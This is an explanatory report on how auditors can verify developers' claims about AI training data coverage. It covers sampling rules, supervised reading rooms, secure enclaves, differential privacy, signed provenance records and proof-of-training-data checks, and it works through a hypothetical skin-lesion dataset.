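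| Data that others had said must not be collected | 100 further items | None |

The main text also bars developers from using a source, such as a website, if more than 5% of a random sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information.

The hand check is statistically strong. If only 95% of a developer's texts were acceptable, a random sample of 4,000 would reach the 96% pass mark about 0.2% of the time. The requirement to find no prohibited items in a sample of 100 is weaker, because up to 3% of the data could still be prohibited, by the rule of three. The software check covers far more items, but a larger sample does not correct the software's mistakes. If a filter missed half of the unwanted content, it would report 2% when the true figure was 4%, and the data would pass.

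These tests check for unwanted content, such as incitement to subvert state power, pornography, discrimination and violations of privacy or intellectual property, not for representativeness. The standard comes closest to a coverage rule where it requires developers to have several sources for each language and type of data, and to combine domestic and foreign data "reasonably". A developer could meet the first requirement for Swahili with two websites, however little text they contained.

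GB/T standards are recommendations, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes this one as the de facto benchmark for registering large models. Developers must register public-facing services before launch. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use already registered models had completed a simpler procedure.

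Developers appear to draw and check the samples themselves. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the 2024 draft, reports that they could hire an outside agency but that, according to industry insiders, almost none had. It quotes an anonymous technology worker who suggested that companies might hide non-compliant data from regulators. The standard's instructions for sampling training data do not require developers to commit to a dataset first, so a dishonest developer could replace unfavourable items. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify developers' detailed submissions.

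Chinese regulators do test the models. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that companies give officials test accounts before launch and may have to adjust a model several times before it passes. The authorities do not publish what they test, but the interviewees agreed that content is the top priority. Provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires.

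Auditors could use the same samples to check coverage claims with little extra work. The people who read 4,000 random texts for unwanted content could also note the language of each. If 5% of the documents were in Swahili, the readers could estimate that share to within about 0.7 percentage points.

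## Can an auditor examine the data without taking a copy?

An auditor can check a coverage claim while the data stay under the developer's control. The auditor can visit a supervised reading room, send the developer a query to run, or have an agreed program count the records inside a secure enclave. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose operator cannot read or alter what happens there.

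| Arrangement | Who does the analysis | What the auditor takes away | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | The auditor, on the developer's computer | Notes and approved extracts | The computer holds the real dataset |
| Remote query | The developer, with the auditor's program | An approved summary | The developer ran that program on the real dataset |
| Secure enclave | An agreed program on a protected chip | A signed result | The chip and its maker |

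Lawyers already use reading rooms in copyright suits. Remote queries and enclaves have mostly appeared in research trials.

### The terms of a reading room

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data for the articles. It offered to let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search the data themselves, on laptops in a room in San Francisco, and the court agreed.

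According to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), a group of authors suing OpenAI could inspect the company's training datasets on a computer with no network connection after signing a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log.

Microsoft's terms in the Times case are more detailed. They appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), which covers data used in the later stages of training OpenAI's language models:

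- Inspectors give five days' notice and work from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days. If they ask in advance, Microsoft must make a reasonable effort to let their searches run around the clock.
- They can ask Microsoft to install their own licensed software, normally with seven days' notice, and Microsoft may not refuse unreasonably.
- They may not bring in phones, cameras or drives. Their notes may include statistics, such as the number of search hits, but no copied training data.
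- Microsoft may watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
- They can request limited extracts for court papers. Microsoft has seven business days to supply these or object.

Such terms would work better for a coverage audit than for a copyright lawsuit. A newspaper has to search the whole dataset for its articles, while the auditor of the hypothetical skin-lesion company needs to open only about 400 random images. Three dermatologists could each rate those in just over an hour and write in their notes that 48 of the 400 showed dark skin. But the order treats notes as highly confidential, so under the same terms the auditor would need permission to publish that figure.

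The auditor would also need to know that the computer holds the dataset the company committed to. Software could check each opened image against the published Merkle root, but the company controls the computer and could rig it to approve any image. It would be safer for the auditor to bring an offline computer, have the company copy the sampled images and their proofs onto it, and leave its drive behind after the check.

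### Disputes over the OpenAI inspection

In a July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers suing OpenAI, reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They also said OpenAI refused to install some software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches that were still running.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' search data from one of the two virtual machines set aside for them. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the file names or folder structure, so the publishers had to redo a week's work, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

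The motion asks the court to penalise OpenAI, mainly because the publishers believe the company was able to search its data all along. They say an OpenAI witness admitted this in April 2026, though much of his testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Whoever is right, an auditor would benefit from asking a developer at the start, on the record, which searches and counts of its data it has already made.

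A related dispute concerns a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI then delivered the sample with over 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the redacted sample "unusable".

Replacements on that scale could ruin a coverage audit. If the skin-lesion company replaced 20 of the 400 sampled images (5%) with dark-skin ones, the expected count would rise from 48 to 68, above the pass mark of 67.

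Courts can also order a developer to hand over the data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which a court did this and told the parties to update their security protocol to protect the dataset from cyber breaches.

### Sending the query to the data

Remote queries let an auditor examine a dataset without visiting the developer or looking at private records. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, and EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested this approach on a training dataset of over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied a non-public set with many documents about three biological agents: the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The evaluator had to find out whether the dataset contained information about these agents, which were relatively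 harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the procedure:

1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same format as the real data but none of the private contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could approve it or ask for changes.
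4. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real documents.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, but not the documents.

The program gave a document a high score if a search term appeared often in it but rarely in the dataset as a whole. It flagged about 60 documents. In the table, precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the program found. The last column is recall divided by precision.

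| Search term | Precision | Recall | Documents flagged per relevant document in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| RSV | 0.11 | 0.60 | 5.5 |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 | 2.7 |

These results were good enough to show that the dataset contained the agents, which was all the evaluator wanted to know. They would be much less useful for checking a coverage claim, which depends on amounts. An auditor who simply counted the flagged documents would get the right number for subtilis, because the misses and false alarms cancelled out, but would overstate the number for RSV more than fivefold.

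The team could calculate these error rates because it knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a commercial dataset would not know this, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a program's performance before sending it. The developer could also release a few documents for the auditor to check by hand.

The demonstration did not prove that EleutherAI had run the program as submitted, or on the promised dataset. OpenMined lists this kind of verification as future work. EleutherAI was a willing partner with no obvious reason to cheat, but the skin-lesion company might run the count on other images or type in "100,000". Having the program also calculate the dataset's Merkle root wouldn't help, because the company already knows the root and could type that in too.

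The review step also lets the developer veto queries. A company that expected an embarrassing answer could object on privacy grounds, so the parties should agree beforehand on acceptable reasons for refusal and on who settles disputes.

### How a secure enclave works

With a secure enclave, which engineers usually call a trusted execution environment, the developer can run the auditor's program but can't change it unnoticed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use enclaves for biometric authentication and cloud companies offer them to customers as "confidential computing".

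The processor isolates the enclave by encrypting its memory and keeping out all other software, including the operating system. As the program loads, the processor also computes a hash of the code, called a measurement.

In remote attestation, the processor uses a secret key to sign a report containing this hash, and the chip maker certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. An auditor in another country can then check which program the developer started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the type of enclave, an up-to-date list of approved programs, and trust in the chip maker's system for certifying reports.

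The skin-lesion company and its auditor could use an enclave like this:

1. The company publishes the Merkle root of its 500,000 images.
2. The company and the auditor agree on a counting program, and each works out its hash.
3. The company starts the program in an enclave. The auditor sends it a new random number, so that the company cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The program reads every image, recalculates the root and counts the images that show dark skin.
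5. The processor signs a report that ties together the program's hash, the random number, the root and the count.
6. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash, the random number and the root with the expected values.

The result depends on how the program recognises dark skin. If the program adds up the company's own labels, the processor will sign the false 20%. If it runs a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the result will be 15.2%, which the auditor can correct to 12% with the Rogan-Gladen formula.

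The correction works only if those error rates hold for the company's images, so the auditor would still want dermatologists to check some of them. In a reading room, the dermatologists could rate 400 randomly chosen images, 200 that the program marked as dark and 200 that it marked as light. This would give a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for 400 images drawn from the whole dataset.

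The auditor may also want to keep the classifier secret. A company that knew which classifier the auditor would use could darken photographs of light-skinned people until the classifier labeled them as dark-skinned, before publishing the root. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a procedure that keeps both sides' files secret. Each side checks the enclave's attestation, then sends its files encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

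### What enclaves cost in trials

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial most like the dark-skin count. The researchers used an enclave on an Intel processor to report the race and sex makeup of 11,852 photographs of faces. Loading, preparing and counting the data took about 54 seconds, and hashing and attestation added 1.1 seconds, or 2%. The program only tallied existing labels, so it would have repeated any mistakes in them.

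Large datasets are harder because they may not fit in the enclave's protected memory. The developer controls the disk and could swap a record after the program has checked it but before the program uses it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, prevent this by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it. Training programs often read records in random order, so the researchers combine the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

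H = h(r₁, 1) × h(r₂, 2) × … × h(rₙ, n) mod q.

Here rᵢ is a record, i is its position in the dataset, h is a hash function and q is a very large prime number. Including the position lets the auditor detect whether the developer has rearranged the records.

The team tested the system on 74 million records of text from novels. With the dataset in protected memory, calculating the distribution of an attribute took 339 minutes, almost the same as without attestation. With the dataset on disk, it took 577 minutes, compared with 332 without attestation, because hashing a record took almost as long as analysing it.

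Hashing takes up a smaller share of the running time when the program does more work on each record. The same team ran language models on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own enclave features. Measurement and attestation took 1% to 11% of the time needed to give three models a standard multiple-choice test, and at most 2.3% of the time needed to train them further on new examples. A program that classified skin tone would also run a model on every record, so its overhead might be closer to these figures.

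*Laminator* and *PAL\*M* measure only the overhead that hashing and attestation add to programs already running in an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of the enclave itself by running three AI benchmarks on a small language model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in an Amazon enclave, which was 2.2 times the $2.61 cost on an ordinary processor and 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics processor. Amazon's enclave could not use a graphics processor. The team expected a version with a protected graphics processor to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary processing.

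This overhead would probably not prevent an audit of the skin-lesion company. The counting program only has to process each image once, whereas training usually takes many passes through the data.

### Trust in the chip and in the data

Researchers have published attacks on several kinds of enclave, including attacks by people with physical access to the machine. Some expose the data inside, while others threaten the signing key. Anyone who obtained that key could sign a false count without running the program. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks from their system's protections.

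Physical access is a bigger worry in an audit than in cloud computing. A cloud customer uses an enclave to protect its data from the cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and little interest in any one customer's data. In an audit, the machine may belong to the company under suspicion. The auditor should insist on a data centre that the company's staff cannot enter, and on chips with up-to-date security fixes.

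The auditor also has to trust that the chip maker designed the chip properly, protects its keys and certifies only genuine chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on different makers' hardware, so that people can choose which maker's attestation to trust. But this would put the data on more machines, and a single broken enclave could leak it. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip maker, but they require far more computation.

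Even a flawless enclave shows only that a particular program ran on particular files and produced a particular result. Duddu and colleagues say that attestation does not guarantee that the computation was correct. If the agreed program has a bug, the processor will sign the wrong answer. Their system relies on certificates from outside organisations for facts that no program can calculate, such as where the data came from.

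The skin-lesion company could exploit this by replacing 40,000 of its light-skin images with borrowed or computer-generated pictures of dark skin before it publishes the root. The enclave would correctly report that 20% of the files show dark skin. To detect the deception, the auditor would need evidence of where the images came from, or of which images the company used to train the model.

### How answers can expose patients

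An auditor who never sees an image can still learn private facts by comparing answers. Suppose the auditor asks how many patients in the dataset have melanoma and gets 5,214. The auditor then asks for the same count without men born on 4 March 1961 and gets 5,213. If the dataset includes only one such man, the auditor now knows that he has melanoma. Refusing to release small counts would not prevent this, because both counts are large.

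Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits such leaks by adding random noise to each answer. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A noisy program M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including a person's records can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely, so the answer reveals very little about that person.

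For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. The noise has to increase with Δ, the most that one person can change the count, and it stays within about 3Δ/ε in 95% of cases. With ε at 0.1, that is 30 images if each patient has one image, and 600 if a patient may have up to 20.

| Group | True count | Error with one image per patient | Error with up to 20 images per patient |
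|---|---|---|---|
| All dark skin | 60,000 | ±0.05% | ±1% |
| A group with a 0.1% share | 500 | ±6% | ±120% |
| A group at the coverage threshold | 30 | ±100% | ±2,000% |

Differential privacy therefore barely affects a test of the 20% claim, but it can make a test of coverage for small groups useless. Even with one image per patient, a group with no images would appear to reach the threshold of 30 about 2.5% of the time. If 1,000 combinations of skin type, body site and other attributes were empty, about 25 would look covered.

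Each further answer reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. If the total is fixed, the auditor has to accept less precise answers to get more of them. For example, if the company allows a total of 0.1 for ten separate counts, each count gets only 0.01, and its margin of error grows from 30 images to 300.

A dishonest developer could also blame a wrong answer on noise. The agreed program should therefore generate the noise inside the enclave, and the auditor should know how large it is likely to be. Noise of 30 or even 600 images could not explain a discrepancy of 40,000.

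An auditor with a legal duty of confidentiality may not need noisy answers. The auditor could see the exact counts and publish only noisy ones. For a rare group, the company could show the auditor 30 images in a reading room instead of providing a count.

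## What do signed provenance records prove?

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where data came from and what was done to it. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. These records help an auditor most when parties with different interests sign them, because a false statement by one party may then contradict another's. A secure enclave would count borrowed or computer-generated images in the hypothetical skin-lesion company's dataset like any others, but provenance records could help expose them.

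### One image from clinic to training run

Suppose a clinic photographs a mole on a light-skinned patient, and the photograph ends up among the company's 500,000 images. Four signed records could follow it.

| Step | Who signs | What the signer states |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The clinic | The image's hash, the date and place, a code number for the patient, and skin type II, as judged by the dermatologist |
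| Transfer | A data broker | The hashes of all images in the delivery, the clinic that supplied each one, and the permitted uses |
| Preparation | The company | The hashes of the original and the cropped image, the filters it passed, and a new skin label, type IV |
| Training | The company | The Merkle root of the final dataset and the hash of the resulting model |

To sign a record, the signer's computer combines the record's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if any character of the record has changed. The auditor also needs evidence that the public key belongs to the clinic, usually a certificate from an organisation that has verified the clinic's identity. Cropping changes the image's hash, so the company's preparation record has to link the new hash to the old one.

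All four signatures would be valid even though the company's software mislabelled the image. An auditor who saw only the company's records would count the image as dark skin. An auditor who also had the clinic's record would find two different skin types for one patient and know to look at the photograph.

A signer can set its own clock to any date, so an outside timestamp authority can sign the record's hash together with the time the hash arrived. This proves that the record existed by then, but not that the clinic took the photograph that day. If the clinic's records have timestamps from 2023, the company cannot have invented them for an audit in 2026.

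*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends that users first decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature, and only then believe the signed claims. If a claim turns out to be false, users can trust that signer less in future. This may deter a signer with a long-term reputation from making false claims, but it does little for a hospital that has already bought the classifier.

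Signatures cannot show that the records are complete. The company could buy another 200,000 images of light skin, train the model on them and leave them out of every record.

### What the main schemes record

Four kinds of record are relevant to coverage claims, though their designers had different purposes in mind.

| Scheme | Entries relevant to coverage | Use in 2025 and 2026 | Who checks the entries |
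|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and dataset cards | Makeup of the data, subgroups, collection methods | Public datasets | Usually nobody outside |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, place and date of collection, intended use | Large companies; open standard in draft | The data's recipient, if anyone |
| C2PA Content Credentials | Time and place of creation, edits, use of AI | Cameras, editing software, media platforms | Outsiders vet the products that create credentials, not each statement |
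| Signed software records | Datasets and other inputs used to build a model | Model publishers, including NVIDIA | Users can check signatures, but usually not the statements |

Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in a 2021 paper, address coverage most directly. They include questions about whether a dataset identifies subgroups, such as age groups, and how large each one is. Other questions are about whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, how anyone verified that the sample is representative. The dataset's makers answer these questions themselves and normally don't sign the answers. Signing a datasheet would stop the company from quietly changing its 20% figure later, but would not correct the figure if it was wrong.

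The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, published its standards in July 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 member organisations, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote them. A committee at OASIS, a standards organisation, is now developing them into an open standard. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft to public review until 12 June 2026.

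Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, lists eight areas that the standards cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. None of these is a breakdown by group. The most useful entry for coverage may be "origin geography". Sparrell (2025) asked the committee what this meant in *"Origin geography" history question*. Kristina Podnar of the Alliance replied that it was the city, state or country where someone collected or created the data. A clinic in Bogotá that read "Vienna, Austria" in this entry would know that the patients may differ from its own, but not what skin types they have.

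IBM tested the standards before their release. OASIS's *Call for Participation* cites IBM's finding that it approved outside data for use in 58% less time, and its own data in 62% less. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) acknowledges that other changes to IBM's technology and procedures contributed to the improvement. IBM's own AI ethics experts, rather than outsiders, checked the trial entries for completeness and accuracy. Outsiders may not be able to see real entries. In *Use cases and data source mapping*, Podnar (2025) told the OASIS committee that a non-disclosure agreement covered the data values from Alliance members.

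Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to a photograph. They hold details such as when and where someone took it, later edits, and any use of AI. A credential could show that a picture of dark skin was computer-generated if the program that made the picture added a credential and nobody removed it.

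C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how a single credential can cover a whole dataset. The credential lists the address and hash of each file, and can do so separately for the training, test and evaluation data. The guidance suggests that statistical analysis of these parts can prove that they are representative of the real world. That claim is too strong, because the credential only identifies the files, and an auditor still needs correct labels and a target population to compare the data with.

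The credential of a cropped image can include the original's credential, but usually not the original image, so the auditor must either rely on a record that the software checked the original at the time or get the original from the clinic. If someone crops an image in a program that does not support credentials, the next signer implicitly vouches for that change too.

C2PA announced that it had launched a programme in late 2025 to vet the products that create credentials, and that TikTok had joined its steering committee in July 2026. Most of this activity concerns published content, not training data, because media companies want to show where pictures came from.

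The fourth scheme adapts records that software publishers use to guard against tampering. Google (2023) describes SLSA, a specification under which the system that builds a program signs a list of everything that went into it. For a model, the list would include the training datasets. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced the first full version of a related project, which signs the hashes of a model's files. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. These signatures show that a model file came from NVIDIA unaltered, but not which data produced it. Support for signed records of a model's inputs was planned for later versions of the signing project.

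Another standard on data provenance, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), had reached its final draft by July. Sharif has proposed signed attestations of training data in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

### How reliable are unchecked records?

The largest public test of dataset records checked licences, the terms on which people may use the data. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. For each dataset, they compared the licence listed on three websites with what the dataset's creators had written. They accepted a licence only if the creators had applied it to the data and not merely to the accompanying code. Legal experts helped design the procedure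 and sort the licences by permitted use.

Hugging Face, one of the three sites, listed no licence for 69% of the datasets. The team reduced the share without a known licence to about 30% by reading papers and project pages. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 datasets, and its category matched the team's for only 260 of them (46%). Of the 432 datasets the team classed as non-commercial or academic only, Hugging Face listed 122 under terms that allowed commercial use. Contributors had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

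These figures show that public records can be badly wrong even about something a reader could look up. IBM likewise reports that public provenance information can be wrong or missing, so its staff have to collect the details by hand. The figures do not give an error rate for skin types, or for signed records that a supplier provides under contract.

Even a correct entry may provide little information about coverage. Mahari and colleagues recorded which languages each dataset contained and used this to score how well the collections represented each country. Their score ignored the amount of text, so a dataset with ten Swahili sentences counted as much as one entirely in Swahili. They also found that text in the languages of poorer countries almost always came from North American or European creators and websites, though they said this was difficult to measure precisely.

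### Checking the records against other evidence

An auditor can test the company's records by asking its suppliers. The auditor should write to them and receive their replies directly, as financial auditors do when they ask a bank to confirm a client's balance. Suppose the company got its images from three suppliers whose doctors had recorded every patient's skin type correctly. The auditor sends each supplier a list of its images in the final dataset and asks how many show dark skin.

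| Supplier | Images in the final dataset | Dark skin, by the company's labels | Dark skin, by the supplier's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | 300,000 | 50,000 | 24,000 |
| Hospital group | 120,000 | 17,000 | 6,000 |
| Clinic network | 80,000 | 33,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |

The replies show that the true figure is 12%, and they also suggest what caused the error. The company's figure is nearly three times too high for the hospital group but only 10% too high for the clinic network. Software that often mistakes light skin for dark would produce this pattern, because it would make the most mistakes where most patients have light skin.

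A supplier's confirmation is good evidence only if the supplier recorded skin type independently. If the broker had used the same software as the company, their figures would agree and both would be wrong. A supplier that depends on the company for business may also confirm whatever it is asked to.

Invoices help the auditor check the number of images. The broker's invoices might show that the company bought 330,000 images, 30,000 more than the final dataset contains. The company should be able to account for the difference, for example as 18,000 duplicates, 7,000 blurred images and 5,000 kept for testing. If it cannot, the auditor should ask whether it discarded images of some groups more often than others.

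To find purchases that the company left out of its records, the auditor has to start from the company's payments and look for matching records. A payment to an unlisted supplier for 200,000 images, for example, would expose the hidden light-skin images. Starting from the records and looking for matching payments would reveal invented entries but not missing ones. Neither check would find unrecorded images that the company got for free, because there would be no payment or record to start from.

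The auditor can also trace a random sample of images back to the original photographs and charts. If the company had replaced 40,000 light-skin images (8% of the dataset) with planted dark-skin ones, a sample of 36 would have a 95% chance of including at least one planted image. In a sample of 400, about 80 images would show dark skin, but 32 of those would have no genuine source. If the auditor counted untraceable images as light skin, the dark-skin count would fall to 48, well below the pass mark of 67. To avoid detection, the company would have to invent a clinic or get a real one to sign false records, so the auditor should confirm that each supplier exists.

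Such a strict rule can penalise an honest company, because clinics close and hospitals delete the keys that link images to patients. Suppose 20% of a dataset's images really do show dark skin, but the auditor cannot trace 10% of the images. In a sample of 400, the expected number of confirmed dark-skin images falls from 80 to 72, and the risk of wrongly rejecting the claim rises from about 5% to 24%. The auditor and the company should therefore agree in advance how many untraceable images to tolerate and what other evidence might replace a missing chart.

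### Data from the open web

Most of these checks fail for data that a developer scraped from websites, because no supplier signed a record or sent an invoice. The developer can sign a log of each page's address, the time of the visit and the hash of the contents, but the log is only the developer's own account. An auditor can visit a sample of the addresses or look them up in a public web archive, but pages change and disappear, so a mismatch does not prove that the developer lied. A timestamp from the day of the crawl would at least show that the developer did not write the log later for the audit.

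Repackaging makes a dataset's origin harder to find. Mahari and colleagues had to scan about 500 academic papers to identify the original sources of their datasets, and 7% of the datasets still drew on undisclosed web pages.

Content Credentials could give some scraped photographs a signed history, but C2PA acknowledges that people can remove the credentials. Invisible watermarks or a search for matching images can sometimes recover them. An auditor should not estimate coverage only from images that still have credentials, because those images may come mainly from newer cameras and large publishers.

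An auditor can check some claims about scraped data, such as the share of documents in Swahili, with a random sample and without involving a supplier. Provenance matters more if the developer claims the text represents Swahili speakers in Tanzania. The developer's log would show which website each page came from, but not whether a Tanzanian wrote it or a program translated it from English.

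## How can an auditor tell whether the model was trained on the declared data?

An auditor can test the declaration if the developer kept a detailed record of the training run. This record contains the data in the order the developer used them, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor looks for places where the checkpoints do not fit the data. No practical method gives certainty, but several would probably expose a lie as large as the one below. The signed provenance records, by contrast, connect the dataset to the model only through the developer's own signature.

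Suppose the invented skin-lesion company replaced 40,000 of its light-skin images with borrowed pictures of dark skin before publishing the Merkle root, so that a random sample would confirm the 20% claim. But it trained the model on its original 500,000 images, of which 12% show dark skin.

### What a proof of training data must establish

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a procedure that convinces an auditor of which data produced a given set of weights. A developer that reports the true dataset should pass with high probability, and one that reports a different dataset should fail with high probability. They set two conditions:

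- Uniqueness: even with a great deal of time, the developer cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same weights in an honest training run.
- Faithfulness: the auditor can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced.

Without uniqueness, the company could search for a false dataset and a convenient starting point that really do lead to its weights. The auditor could then repeat every step of the training and find nothing wrong.

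An auditor could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The results would also differ slightly from the originals. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same computation can give different numbers on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if the chip schedules the work differently. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 when added from left to right, but 1.01 when the two small numbers are added first.

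Choi and colleagues therefore look for tests that need much less compute than training. They accept that such tests will almost certainly miss a lie about a few records. This limitation matters little for a claim about a group's share of the data, because a handful of images barely changes that share.

Their work builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a method designed for resolving disputes over who owns a model and for checking outsourced training. The developer logs checkpoints and the examples used between them, and a verifier recomputes some of the steps. The method was meant to make forging a log take at least as much computation as training the model. That would deter a thief who wants to avoid that computation, but a developer that lies about coverage has already trained the model and may be willing to do as much computation again.

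Proof of learning did not achieve even this narrower aim. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) shows that dishonest developers can defeat its checks, and concludes that building a provably robust version requires a better understanding of deep learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier paper by Shavit, adapted the idea for regulators who want to check compliance with rules on large training runs.

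### Fixing the order of the data

In the protocol of Choi and colleagues, the developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which contains the training data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The checkpoints divide the run into segments. The developer must also derive its random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

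Here d₁ to dₐ are the records, H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings together, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the records. The last records in that order become the validation set, which the developer keeps out of training. An auditor can recompute the seed from the hashes of the records, without the records themselves.

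If the company had followed this rule with its original images, replacing even one of them afterwards would give a different seed and a completely different order. The checkpoints would then fit the original order but not the order derived from the declared dataset. Trying all 4.3 billion values of r would not help the company, because 500,000 images have vastly more possible orders. To deceive the auditor, it would have to derive the order from the false dataset before training and then train on other images. The memorization test and segment retraining are meant to catch that.

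If the company starts with a model that someone has already trained, such as a general image classifier, the seed cannot set the starting weights. Jia and colleagues would require the earlier model to have a valid proof of its own. Without one, the auditor knows only which images the company used in its own part of the training.

### Memorization after each segment

A model usually does better on examples it has recently trained on than on similar ones it has never processed. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model's answer is worse. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

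M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d.

The jump during segment i is the score at the checkpoint that ends the segment minus the score at the one before:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the average validation loss falls from 0.60 to 0.58 over a segment, while the loss on one image in the segment falls from 0.61 to 0.50. The image's score rises from −0.01 to 0.08, a jump of 0.09. If the company had left the image out, the image's loss would probably have fallen by only about as much as the average validation loss, and the jump would have been close to zero.

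The auditor can use these jumps to check the declared order of the data. An image from a declared segment has an even chance of a jump above the median for all the training data if the order is wrong, and a higher chance if it is right. An auditor who samples 100 images and finds 65 above the median can be fairly confident in the order, because a wrong order would produce a count that high only about 0.2% of the time.

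The jumps also give an upper bound on the fraction of data the developer skipped. The auditor picks a small percentage p, such as 10%, and finds the value below which that share of the validation records' jumps fall. Then the auditor calculates

λ = (share of the segment's records below that value) / (share of validation records below it).

Skipped records should behave like validation records, because the model has trained on neither. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, those records alone make λ's numerator at least κ times its denominator, so κ should be no more than λ, apart from sampling error.

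Suppose p is 10%, and 0.5% of the images used in training have jumps below the cutoff. For an honest company, λ would be 0.5% / 10% = 5%. The dishonest company skipped 8% of its declared images, so 0.92 × 0.5% + 0.08 × 10% = 1.26% of all its declared images would have jumps below the cutoff, and λ would be 12.6%. In a sample of 5,000 images, 1% of the dataset, the auditor would expect 63 below the cutoff instead of 25.

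A test on the dark-skin images alone would be more sensitive, because the company skipped 40% of those it declared. About 4.3% of the declared dark-skin images would fall below the cutoff, so λ would be 43%. The auditor should compare the declared images with dark-skin images from the validation set, in case the model's loss changes differently for that group.

### Results for GPT-2 and Pythia

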